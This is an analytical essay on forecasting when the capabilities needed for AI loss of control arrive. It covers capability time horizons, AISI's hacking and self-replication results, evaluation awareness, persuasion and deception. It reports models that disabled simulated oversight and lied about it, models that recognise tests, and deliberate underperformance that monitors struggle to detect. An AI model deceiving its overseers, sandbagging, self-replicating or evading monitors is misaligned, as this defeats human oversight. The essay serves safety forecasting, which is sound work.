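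One small missing capability can prevent a task from being fully automated. *The Shape of AI*, Ethan Mollick's essay in One Useful Thing, describes a study in which GPT-4.1 took two days to reproduce and update 12 Cochrane reviews, which are large syntheses of medical research. The researchers estimated that this would take people about 12 work-years. The model could not open supplementary files or email authors for unpublished data. Mollick writes that these gaps accounted for less than 1% of the errors, but they meant a person still had to handle the edge cases.

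### Effort directed at the bottleneck

One objection is that once developers know C is holding their systems back, they will move money and people to it, which can bring its crossing date forward.

Mollick argues in One Useful Thing that AI companies concentrate their work on bottlenecks, and that models rapidly got better at mathematics once it had become an obvious barrier. Slides are another example. Models used to make them by writing code, which kept the results dull. When Google's image generator Nano Banana Pro became good enough, Google's NotebookLM could produce each slide as a single picture. Mollick borrows the historian Thomas Hughes's term "reverse salient" for the one problem that holds back a whole system, and he expects AI to improve suddenly each time a company fixes one.

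This is a good reason to expect C's date to move, but the maximum rule applies just as well to the new dates. Gorban and colleagues worked out what happens when someone directs effort at the worst factor. In their model, an organism faces several harmful pressures, has a limited resource for countering them, and does only as well as its worst remaining pressure allows. They proved that the best strategy is to use the resource on the worst pressure until it equals the next worst, then on both together until they equal the third, and so on.

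The same mathematics applies if the pressures are waiting times. Suppose developers want the whole set as early as possible, and each unit of effort brings any one capability forward by a month. With 18 units, the best plan is to spend about 12 on C and six on B, so that both cross at around month 19.5. The first six or so units, all spent on C, each bring the joint crossing date forward by a month. After that, each month takes two units because B and C have to move together, and it would take three if they caught up with A. Spending effort this way also makes the capabilities arrive closer together, so there may no longer be a single lagging one.

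That calculation assumes that a unit of effort brings C forward as much as it would any other capability. If it brings C forward by only a quarter of a month, all 18 units go to C and the set is complete at about month 27. How far effort can bring the date forward therefore depends mostly on how much each unit speeds up the slowest capability.

Some capabilities probably respond poorly. Helen Toner, in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, a talk on why AI may stay much better at some things than others, gives several reasons:

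- Developers can train a model hard on tasks with a clear signal of success, such as mathematics and code, but many tasks have no such signal.
- Some work depends on context that nobody can paste into a model. Toner's example is a colleague who manages grants through several clumsy university systems and has to know which guidance is out of date and whom to call.
- In some settings, other people are actively trying to make the system fail.
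- Some work is physical.

Toner thinks AI is probably improving at many of these things, and she does not claim that it will never manage them. She argues that the order in which capabilities arrive, and the time between them, deserve more attention.

Her reasons suggest that some of the capabilities needed for loss of control will be easier to train than others. Cyber skill is fairly easy to train because an attack either works or doesn't. Hiding from alert overseers is harder because they can adapt, and so is persuading an employee over several months, which depends on context and on a relationship. Mollick has a similar doubt about memory because models do not permanently learn from new tasks, and he thinks this may be harder to fix than researchers expect.

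Economic theory gives the objection some support. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy in which machines get better at a task as data about it accumulates. When tasks are complements, meaning that more of one is a poor substitute for another, capital flows disproportionately to the tasks with little data, and productivity on the next task to be automated keeps pace with the rest. But this result requires the relevant data to keep growing without limit, and data on how to deceive a competent overseer may not. The result also describes the long run, so it doesn't give a date.

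Developers have strong commercial reasons to lengthen autonomous work but very little reason to make their models better at deceiving the people who oversee them, and many are working against such deception. If deception is the lagging capability, legitimate developers probably won't speed it up on purpose, though it could still improve as a side effect of other work. In the AXRP interview, Rein suggested that if the training methods behind progress in software are general, extending them to neglected domains might be relatively easy. Developers can also work on the wrong capability. In the example, B looks like the weakest capability for almost two years, but effort spent on B during that time doesn't change the joint crossing date.

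AI systems might also supply the effort themselves. If A is the ability to do AI research, crossing its threshold could speed up progress on B and C. Suppose that research on both goes twice as fast from month 13. B then crosses its threshold at about month 19 and C between months 22 and 23, so all three capabilities are in place about nine months early. Progress in A now affects the date, because each month gained in A brings C forward by half a month.

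Researchers disagree about how large such a speed-up would be. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI research in which AI does some tasks and people do the rest. Growth slows if the set of tasks that only people can do shrinks too slowly, because those tasks take up a rising share of the cost of research and eventually determine its pace. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) is more optimistic, citing indirect evidence that hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent an intelligence explosion, in which AI progress feeds on itself, if automation advances quickly enough. In both papers, the outcome depends on how quickly the last tasks are automated, and there is little evidence on that.

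Forecasters should allow for a sudden jump in the lagging capability, and worry more about one as the other capabilities arrive. A breakthrough in C at month 10 would still leave more than a year before B crossed. Between months 25 and 32 only C is missing, so the same breakthrough would complete the set immediately. The breakthrough might not have to be large. The developers of OSWorld, a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can operate ordinary computer software, found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of the 550 failures they sampled. METR cites this as a possible reason why time horizons for computer use were so short, though it doubts that clicking explains the equally poor results on a web-browsing benchmark.

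## How fast capabilities grow in different domains

The worked example assumed that one capability grows five times as fast as another. The real difference may be that large, or there may be hardly any. Measuring it requires horizons for several domains in the same unit, and METR made the first systematic attempt at this in July 2025. Since then, other groups have measured horizons for hacking, and OpenAI and Google have published figures on the research work their staff hand to AI agents.

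### Nine benchmarks in one unit

METR mostly reused existing results. It chose nine benchmarks that had published scores for many leading models and some record of how long the tasks take people. The study covered software, programming contests, mathematics contests, science questions, computer use, self-driving and video.

Most benchmark scores are a single percentage, which isn't enough to determine both a model's horizon and how steeply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR estimated both where it had results for individual tasks, or for groups such as easy, medium and hard. For the other benchmarks, it used the average steepness from its own software tasks, where each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8, and searched for the horizon that would reproduce the published score.

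In an invented benchmark, a third of the tasks take people five minutes, a third take 20 minutes and a third take 80 minutes. With the borrowed steepness, a model with a 40-minute horizon succeeds on about 86% of the five-minute tasks, 65% of the 20-minute tasks and 35% of the 80-minute tasks, for an average of 62%. A published score of 62% therefore converts to a horizon of 40 minutes. A score of 90% converts to 6.4 hours and 95% to about 16 hours, even though no task takes longer than 80 minutes. Near the top of the scale, a few flawed questions can more than double the estimated horizon.

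METR warns that the shortcut can produce large errors far from a benchmark's median task length. On METR's own software suite, the shortcut's results differed from those of the full method by less than a factor of two, and usually by less than 25%.

AI time horizons were roughly 50 to 200 minutes on science questions, mathematics contests, programming contests and METR's own software tasks, and they doubled every two to six months. METR's tasks were in the middle of that group, with a horizon of about 100 minutes and a doubling time of about four months, so the fast growth was not unique to them.

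METR measured computer use with two benchmarks: OSWorld, in which an agent works from images of the screen, and WebArena, in which it works from the underlying structure of web pages. As of March 2025, the best horizons on these were 40 to 100 times shorter than in the leading group, a minute or two compared with 100 minutes. Horizons were growing at a similar rate in both groups, so the formula for the wait until a threshold also gives the lag between them. A 50-fold gap is 5.6 doublings, or about 23 months at four months per doubling, which is why METR put computer use about two years behind.

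Self-driving was the exception, with the slowest growth at about 0.6 doublings a year. METR measured it differently, using the average time between failures in Tesla's software. Thomas Kwa, who worked on the study, had posted an early version, *Cross-domain time horizon*, in which Tesla's horizon grew sixfold in three years. That implies a doubling time of about 14 months rather than 20, so the estimate depends on the method. One reader objected that Tesla is not the leader in self-driving and that Waymo would be a better test. Kwa replied that Waymo's data seemed to start only in September 2024 and covered crashes and injuries, not human takeovers. The slow trend may therefore reflect Tesla's progress more than that of self-driving as a whole.

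Video benchmarks produced no usable horizon. On Video-MME, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly about clips shorter than two minutes and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that trend continued, accuracy would stay above 50% until videos were more than 1,000 minutes long. METR suspected that long irrelevant stretches might explain this, so it ran GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions from a different benchmark, which marks the relevant parts of each video. Doubling the length of those parts lowered success by less than one percentage point, and the confidence interval included zero.

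According to METR, longer tasks are usually harder because they contain more steps, and the chances of success at each step multiply together. A question about a long film may need no more steps than a question about a short one. Video length is also a poor measure of how long a person needs to answer, because people skip through. Kwa tried one question about a 30-to-60-minute video and judged that a person could answer it in about three minutes by searching the transcript.

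METR found exponential or faster growth in every domain it could measure, with no slowdown in any. This is limited evidence about other domains, because benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes them easy to train on. METR also suspects that researchers build benchmarks in domains where they expect progress soon. It left dangerous capabilities for future work, so none of the nine benchmarks tested hacking, persuasion or deception.

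### Computer use in 2026

AI no longer looked so weak at computer use a year after METR's data on it ended. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, scored 75% on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the OSWorld benchmark, compared with a human baseline of 72.4%.

This does not mean that computer use has caught up with software. People finish OSWorld's tasks quickly, so a high score shows reliability on short tasks. Suppose the typical task takes a person two minutes, and success falls with task length as steeply as in METR's data. A 75% score then corresponds to a 50% horizon of about seven minutes. If the horizon was two minutes in March 2025 and doubled every four months, it would have reached 16 minutes by the time of that score. The estimates are too rough for the difference to mean much, but neither suggests that computer use closed a two-year gap in one year. It seems to have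 kept growing at roughly the earlier rate.

A pathway that requires an agent to click through an unfamiliar administration panel for a few minutes may therefore no longer be limited by this capability. If the agent has to run someone's accounts through a graphical interface for a week, the OSWorld score gives almost no information, because the benchmark has no tasks like that.

### Hacking

In June 2025, Sean Peters applied METR's method to five offensive cybersecurity benchmarks in *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*. The best models had a 50% success rate on tasks that take humans six minutes, and that task length had been doubling about every five months. For one set of short command-line tasks, somebody completed a few by hand to measure the human times, and the rest of the times were estimates.

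In a later post, Peters listed the study's weaknesses. Each model attempted each task only once, the human time estimates relied heavily on AI assistance, and all the longer tasks came from capture-the-flag competitions, in which players break into a prepared system to find a hidden piece of text. He and Jack Payne planned an extension with several attempts per task, a paid security expert to estimate the times, and two benchmarks built on real vulnerabilities, CVE-Bench and CyberGym.

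A 2026 study by the AI safety firm Lyptus Research uses much the same method. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the firm worked with ten professional security experts and found that these capabilities doubled every 9.8 months for models since 2019 and every 5.7 months for models since 2024. The newsletter *Import AI 452* reports that the top models, GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, had a 50% success rate on tasks that take experts 3.1 and 3.2 hours, respectively. Both results are above both trend lines.

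Joining the two studies into one trend would be misleading. Going from six minutes to three hours takes about five doublings, and only about eight months separate the models, which would mean a doubling time of under two months. Neither study found a doubling time close to that in its own data. The studies used different tasks, human times and numbers of attempts, which probably accounts for much of the jump.

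Measured capability also depends on how much computation a model can use. The Lyptus figures are based on a budget of two million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the study, reports that when the researchers reran GPT-5.3 Codex's failures with 10 million tokens, its horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. That is 1.8 doublings, or about 10 months of progress at the measured rate. The higher figure is less certain because it is an extrapolation: the longest tasks in any of the seven benchmarks take people 6.8 hours. Part of the gain may also come from the extra attempt, since rerunning only the failures gives a model a second chance at every task it missed while it keeps its lucky successes.

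According to the same summary, GLM-5, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run, is 5.7 months behind the leading closed models. This lag is the delay between the leading developers' crossing date and everyone else's.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses a stricter success rate. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports the 80% horizon on a suite of self-contained tasks such as reverse engineering and attacking websites. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes on this suite.

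In November 2025, AISI estimated the doubling time at eight months. In February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months for models since late 2024. Leaving out any single model gave figures between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the revised estimate doesn't depend heavily on any one model in the sample. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were well above both trends. AISI says it is unclear whether they are a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

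Progress was much faster than the trends predicted. Getting from 16 minutes to eight hours takes 4.9 doublings, which is 39 months at AISI's November rate and 23 months at its February rate. Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025, and by the following spring Mythos Preview was completing all six of the suite's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt.

Those six tasks are also the main weakness of the measurement. The longest takes 12 hours and AISI has few human completion times for any of them, so the suite can't be used to tell how fast the newest models' success rates would fall on longer tasks. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task because, without the limit, success rates are too high to calculate a horizon. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six long tasks every time under the limit, and the sixth every time without it.

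AISI also runs simulated attacks on small company networks, which it calls cyber ranges. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed a 32-step range called "The Last Ones" in six of 10 attempts and a harder one, "Cooling Tower", in three of 10. No model had completed "Cooling Tower" before. These results show that success on short, separate tasks has carried over to longer attacks that need planning. However, the model starts with access to the network and nobody defends it, so the results do not show how models would do against an alert security team.

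### Software that is easy to check

Horizons can differ as much within a domain as between domains. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a 2026 essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, estimates that the 50% horizon for software engineering (SWE) tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas is about 20 times longer than on METR's suite, and that a factor well above 100 is plausible. Its author had expected a factor of about four.

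As of March 2026, the author estimated this horizon at between a month and several years of human work, assuming the AI's budget matched the cost of a person doing the job. Twenty times the 12 hours METR measured for Opus 4.6 is 240 hours, or six weeks of full-time work, near the bottom of that range. The horizon would be far shorter at 90% success.

The explanation is that an agent can check its own programming work. It writes a set of tests, changes the program, runs the tests and repeats. A bad decision wastes some time, but a test usually exposes it and the agent tries again. Checkable tasks also help with training, because a program can score the model's attempts. The author thinks this could produce faster than exponential growth, because once an agent reliably notices and repairs its own mistakes, each further doubling of task length becomes easier than the one before.

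The evidence is a handful of trials, and the essay does not say exactly what the tasks were. Two were software projects that would take people three to 30 years of labour. Agents appeared to do the equivalent of three to 12 months of useful work on them, although the code was of low quality and the author had to remind the agents to keep going. On an AI research task to improve something already well optimised, they made a few days' to a little over a week's progress, held back by poor ideas and poor choices about which ideas to pursue. These are one experienced user's estimates, with no human times for comparison, so the factor of 20 is an informed guess.

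The author thinks judgement improves substantially more slowly than the general ability to act as an agent. One possible reason is that judgement depends mostly on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, which the author thinks advances two to three times more slowly than AI overall. This is a guess, but it matters when a danger requires both hacking, where success is easy to check, and abilities that depend on judgement.

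### Research work inside OpenAI and Google

Benchmarks leave out most work that is hard to check. Since September 2026, AI companies have published data on real tasks that their researchers give to agents, which include some hard-to-check work.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the first of two posts with that main title, describes how an AI classifier examines sessions in which researchers used coding agents, estimates how long a person would have needed for the task and judges whether the agent succeeded. Between January and July 2026, success rates generally rose at several task lengths. In over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, though, a person had stepped in at least once. OpenAI leaves out sessions whose outcome the classifier could not determine. If those were mostly failures, the published rates are too high.

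OpenAI's November 2026 post *Research acceleration* reports how often agents completed tasks on their own. From March to October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success varied widely by type of work, with agents completing 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% that involved launching them, and 25% that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds August-to-October success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

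These figures are percentages, but two task lengths are enough for a rough horizon. Place each range at its geometric middle, 2.8 and 5.7 hours, and draw the logistic curve through both points:

| Month | Success at 2–4 hours | Success at 4–8 hours | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 23% | 13% | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | 46% | 35% | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

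The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, which is close to the benchmark trends. The 80% horizon barely grew, because success rose most on the longer tasks and the curve became flatter. But the 80% figures are sensitive to small changes in the success rates. If the March rate for the shorter tasks had been 24% instead of 23%, the March horizon at 80% would also be 16 minutes, erasing all the growth. The same change would lengthen the doubling time at 50% only from five months to six.

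The mix of tasks also changed, and Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement may come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate. The data also excludes work that researchers don't delegate. High-level planning was still a minimal share of agents' output in August, and OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. By the release of GPT-6.2 Astra on 18 November, some of them described developing ideas in conversation with the company's coding agent.

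Google has published less. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), its safety report on its latest model, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. Some parts of the work are becoming automated, but people are still involved. Google's chart of success by task length covers a single period, so it gives no growth rate.

Naam's estimates of nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI come from these charts. The OpenAI figure matches the 80% horizon in the table above partly by luck, because the table leaves out his upward adjustment and uses only two task lengths. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend would predict. The two points from March and October also suggest slower growth, but they are too imprecise to confirm it.

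Naam's comparison with METR needs more caution. The factor of 33 for OpenAI comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score for AI models, and a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. METR did not measure the same models. Multiplying 16 minutes by 33 gives an extrapolated horizon of nearly nine hours. On METR's chart, Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of four hours in early 2026, or 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. That model is older than the ones OpenAI's researchers were using by October, so the true gap is probably larger than 15. Naam cites an estimate that familiarity with the work could account for up to a factor of 10.

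In an essay in the spring, Redwood Research estimated that time horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies were only two or three times shorter than on METR's suite, and that the gap was not growing quickly. OpenAI's March figures suggest a much larger gap, since 51 minutes is about a fourteenth of the 12 hours that METR found for Opus 4.6. Part of the disagreement must come from the estimates of how long the tasks take people, because nobody has timed OpenAI's staff and METR's contractors on the same work. OpenAI's data is still the better evidence on the size of the gap, because it covers many sessions and the essay gives a personal impression.

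### The estimates side by side

The table includes METR's software horizon for comparison. Each row gives the source's latest figure with both a date and a success rate, if there is one.

| Domain | Date | Success rate | Horizon | Doubling time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, METR's suite | February 2026 | 50% | About 12 hours | 3 to 4 months | Too few tasks hard enough for the best models |
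| Science, mathematics and programming contests, METR | July 2025 | 50% | 50 to 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months | Human times of mixed quality |
| Computer use, METR | March 2025 | 50% | 40 to 100 times shorter than the row above | About 4 months | Steepness of the curve assumed |
| Self-driving, METR | July 2025 | Average time between failures | Not a task length | About 20 months | One company, probably not the leader |
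| Video, METR | July 2025 | None | None | None | Length does not predict difficulty |
| Hacking, Peters | June 2025 | 50% | 6 minutes | About 5 months | One attempt per task, weak human times |
| Hacking, Lyptus study in The Decoder | Early 2026 | 50% | About 3 hours | 5.7 months | Depends heavily on the token budget |
| Hacking, AISI | May 2026 | 80% | 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5; newest models at the suite's limit | 4.7 months before the two newest models | Six long tasks |
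| Easily checked software, Redwood Research | March 2026 | 50% | One month to several years | Not measured | One person's estimate |
| Research tasks at OpenAI, fitted above | October 2026 | 50% | About 2 hours | 5 to 6 months | Mix of delegated tasks changes |
| Research tasks at OpenAI, Naam | October 2026 | 80% | About 16 minutes | Slower than benchmarks | Adjusted by hand |
| Research tasks at Google, Naam | October 2026 | 80% | About 9 minutes | Unknown | One period only |

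### When two horizons can be compared

The table lists three hours for hacking and two for research, but this means AI is better at hacking only if several conditions hold.

Time horizons in different domains are comparable only at the same success rate. With METR's average steepness for the curve of success rate against task length, the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon, so the Lyptus figure of 3.1 hours would become about 38 minutes at 80%. This conversion depends on the steepness, which can change. In the OpenAI data, the 50% horizon was four times the 80% horizon in March and eight times in October. When the curve changes like this, a domain can have one growth rate at 50% and a quite different one at 80%.

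Comparing time horizons across domains requires human times that are measured the same way, but the methods differ. The times for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, are estimates for an engineer who already knows the code, whereas METR's own suite uses people new to the task. For one mathematics benchmark, Kwa timed himself. For a simulated version of the AIME, an American mathematics contest of 15 questions in three hours, METR gave the hardest question about 24 minutes, assuming that it deserves about five times as long as the easiest. It then divided each question's time by the share of strong students who would solve it. That share was 10% for the hardest question, which therefore counts as a task of about four hours, longer than the whole exam. Dividing by the success rate is a reasonable way to account for difficulty, but it lengthens mathematics horizons relative to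 those in domains where researchers skipped that step.

*Against the METR graph*, by Nathan Witkin, criticizes the software baseline more harshly, arguing that METR drew its human times from a very small and biased sample of its peers and that the benchmark therefore shows almost nothing of substance. This is a strong objection to any claim about the absolute length of a horizon, but a weaker one to claims about the growth rate, which barely changed when ErnestScribbler varied the human times.

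Time horizons are meaningful only if task length predicts difficulty. METR dropped a benchmark if, for more than half of the models, doubling a task's length raised the odds of failure by less than a factor of 1.28. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, length mattered for older models, but the best ones did almost as well on long questions as on short ones, so the benchmark's time horizon stopped being meaningful after a few years. Other measures of difficulty can also fail. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, a job's price did not predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it.

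The tasks also have to be long enough to bound the estimate. METR's tasks were too short to bound its interval for Opus 4.6, AISI's are now too short for the newest models, and so are the tasks behind the Lyptus figure of 10.5 hours. In such cases a forecaster can use the horizon as evidence that a model can handle tasks above a certain length, but not as the starting point for counting doublings.

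Finally, a fair comparison requires giving the models similar resources. METR gave them enough computation for their performance to level off, while AISI deliberately gave them less. If hacking capabilities appear to grow more slowly than software capabilities in the table, AISI's limit may explain some of the difference.

Errors in human times affect growth rates less than they affect horizon lengths. If every human time in a domain is too long by the same factor, the horizon is wrong by that factor but the doubling time is still correct. AISI could therefore reasonably compare its doubling time of 4.7 months for hacking with the 4.2 months it calculated from METR's software data at the same 80% success rate, even though the tasks and the people were different. The doubling time is wrong, however, when the error grows with task length. Suppose the estimates are accurate for one-hour tasks,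 but tasks estimated at 16 hours really take eight. Measured progress from one hour to 16 hours is then four doublings when the real progress is three, and a true doubling time of five months looks like 3.75. Human times are most often estimated for the longest tasks, so this error would affect the results of the newest models, whose trend forecasters extrapolate.

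## Required capabilities that have no time-horizon trend

In most accounts, loss of control requires some mix of self-replication, situational awareness, deception, persuasion and strategic judgement, none of which appears in the table above. Forecasters have to estimate crossing dates for these capabilities from other kinds of data, which are sparser and harder to turn into dates.

### Why task length does not measure them

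A time horizon can be measured only if task length predicts difficulty and there are enough tasks at each length to fit a curve. Each of these capabilities fails at least one of these conditions.

One obstacle to self-replication is the identity check that cloud providers and banks run on new customers. A person with a passport passes in minutes, but models have not done so reliably, and the difficulty has nothing to do with how long the task takes. Situational awareness has no human completion time to measure, because no professional has the job of working out whether somebody is testing a language model.

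How hard it is to deceive or persuade someone depends on the target, and fooling a careless overseer for a month may be easier than fooling an alert one for ten minutes. Strategic judgement, meaning the choice of a sound plan when nobody can check it quickly, is hard to measure because a plan's results take months to appear and depend partly on luck, so researchers get very few scored attempts. METR's finding that its staff could use none of the evaluations that models designed is about the nearest thing to a measurement, but it is a single observation and gives no growth rate.

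More testing might not fix this. Uuk and colleagues found no study of any property that scored high on external validity, or how well a result carries over to real use. They suspect that nobody can responsibly reach that standard for the most dangerous properties, since a fully realistic test of self-replication, for example, would mean letting a system try it in the real world.

### Self-replication

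The clearest trend comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025). The institute's RepliBench has 20 evaluations of the skills a system would need to copy itself, which cover obtaining a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), getting computing power, copying the model onto it and staying there. On the 11 evaluations used for the trend, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

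These results come from controlled settings with simplified versions of the real actions, and AISI says that success there does not guarantee the same performance outside. In the third quarter of 2025, the five best models did well at obtaining money and computing power but struggled to copy themselves and keep their access. A real attempt would have to get through every stage in order without anyone noticing, so the weakest stage is a better measure of the danger than the average across stages.

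### Awareness of being tested

Researchers have closely studied whether a model can tell a test from real use, which is one part of situational awareness. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to identify which of 746 transcripts came from evaluations (413) and which came from real use (333). They scored the answers with AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.

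The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three closed developers beat its predecessors. Google's scores rose from 0.76 to 0.87, OpenAI's from 0.78 to 0.83, and Anthropic's from 0.76 to 0.89. Anthropic's series starts with a small model, Haiku 4.5, and ends with a much larger one, Opus 4.6, so part of its rise reflects model size rather than time.

How often a model mentions that it might be in a test is a separate measure. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that this rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also cite an Apollo Research finding that OpenAI's o3 began to reason about how it was being assessed during training aimed purely at capabilities. The skill can therefore grow without any developer wanting it. But a rise within one training run doesn't show how fast the skill grows over calendar time, and forecasters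 can't use it to predict what the next model will do.

Trends measured against model size also don't give dates. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that larger models detect evaluations better, and that the relationship follows a power law. To turn that into a date, a forecaster also needs to know when developers will train models of a given size, and whether size will remain the main source of progress.

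The various measures of evaluation awareness may not track a single ability. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compares several of them across 37 open models and finds that most do not rise and fall together. Telling a model that it was being tested helped weak models and hurt strong ones trained to follow instructions. Forecasters therefore have to say which measure a threshold for evaluation awareness uses, because a model can be past the threshold on one measure and well short on another.

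### Persuasion

AI already persuades people better than human experts do in at least one setting. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral chat, AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and canvassers by about 7 pence.

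When the researchers limited AI to the debaters' message length and typing speed, it only tied with debaters who had by then been coached. In the conversations the researchers could follow up, AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to 10 months.

AI has probably passed the persuasion threshold for a short text chat with a stranger who has little to lose. The pathway in the earlier example requires persuading an employee to give a system access against company rules, perhaps after months of contact. Hackenburg and colleagues say their results may not extend to persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts, and the highest stake in their study was £1. The study was also designed to compare AI with people, not older models with newer ones, so it gives a level of persuasive ability but no growth rate.

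AISI does have a trend for persuasion, but it is measured against the computing power used in training, not time horizon. Models trained with more computing power changed people's political attitudes more. Training a model specifically to persuade helped more than making it bigger, and small open models trained this way could rival much larger ones. Persuasiveness could therefore jump whenever a developer decides to train for it.

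### Deception

Deception has been demonstrated in AI models, but there are hardly any scores for it. The Safety Report by Bengio and colleagues describes laboratory results in which models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. It adds that models showing such behaviour usually fail in basic ways or get caught. Strategic deception has the broadest evidence of the eight properties that Uuk and colleagues consider, with seven separate assessments, but they could not determine whether the models were pursuing a goal or following patterns that the artificial prompts invited.

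AISI's work on deliberate underperformance gives some idea of how well it can be detected. For small models, detectors that read a model's internal activity worked at every level of task difficulty, while monitors that read only its output got worse as tasks got harder. On a larger model doing a more complex task, both lost accuracy. A forecaster would need to know how fast both models and detectors are improving, and two sets of tests aren't enough to estimate either rate.

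### Extrapolating the odds of success

One way to get a date from a success rate is to extend its log-odds in a straight line. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, p / (1 − p), and the log-odds are the logarithm of that. Forecasters use them because a line drawn through the percentages themselves soon passes 100%, whereas log-odds can rise for ever while the success rate only approaches it. The formula resembles the one for time horizons:

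months to target = months elapsed × (L(target) − L(now)) / (L(now) − L(start)), where L(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

AISI's self-replication scores rose from 5% to 60% between early 2023 and summer 2025. In log-odds (L), that is a rise of 3.35, from −2.94 to 0.41. Reaching 95%, where L is 2.94, requires a further rise of 2.54. The first rise took closer to 30 months than 24, so at the same rate the second would take about 23 months. Using 24 months for the first rise would give about 18.

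| Target success rate | Further wait if the rise took 24 months | Further wait if it took 30 months |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7 months | 9 months |
| 90% | 13 months | 16 months |
| 95% | 18 months | 23 months |
| 99% | 30 months | 38 months |

Counting from summer 2025, the 95% row gives a date of early or mid-2027. The date depends much more on the choice of target than on the uncertainty about the period, and the data don't show which target corresponds to danger.

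The starting point is also uncertain, because "less than 5%" could mean 1%. If it does, progress was faster and the 23 months become 15. AISI also notes that it sometimes tested later versions of models released before 2025, which would inflate the early scores and understate the growth.

The bigger weakness is that the method averages success rates across stages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that models succeed 90% of the time at the early stages of replication and 30% at the later ones, for an average of 60%. If the log-odds of the later stages grow at the 30-month rate, those stages need about 34 months to reach 95%, 11 months longer than the estimate based on the average. Success at a stage that requires something models don't have, such as a legal identity, might not follow the trend at all. The method also assumes a steady pace from only two points, which can't test that assumption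 because a straight line fits any two points.

### Ordered levels

Another approach replaces the score with a series of described levels and records when models reach each one. AISI sorts its hacking tasks into four levels by the experience a person would need. In late 2023, models succeeded on fewer than 9% of attempts at apprentice tasks, which suit someone with one to three years in the job. By 2025, the best models succeeded on about half of them, and AISI had tested the first model to complete any expert task, which usually requires more than 10 years' experience.

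Developers' safety frameworks apply a similar idea to danger. They set capability thresholds and make "if-then" commitments to strengthen a model's safeguards if it reaches one. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025.

Capability levels suit abilities like deception because a level's description can specify the opponent, for example "can mislead a trained reviewer who has the full record of its actions". They also bound the date when AI reaches a level, which lies between the dates of the last model tested below it and the first model tested at it.

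The time a capability took to move between past levels is very weak evidence of when it will reach the next one, because nobody knows how far apart the levels are. Suppose a capability takes 14 months to get from level 1 to level 2 and 10 months to get from level 2 to level 3. Level 4, the top level, might take another seven months if the interval keeps shrinking by the same proportion, 12 if the average holds, or several years if it is a much bigger step.

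The declared date can also be too early. In 2025, several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. That was a sensible precaution, but a forecaster who treats it as evidence that the threshold was crossed is using the date when the company could no longer rule out the capability, which may be well before a model had it.

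### Structured expert judgement

When a capability has no score and no agreed ladder, a forecaster can use structured expert judgement, which means fixing the questions and the method of combining answers before asking the experts. The review by Uuk and colleagues is a fair model of the procedure, though it rates evidence and gives no dates. Three of them separately scored every study against the same list of questions and settled differences by majority vote. Their verdict on situational awareness still changed with the strictness of the scoring, so structure makes a judgement easier to check but not much firmer.

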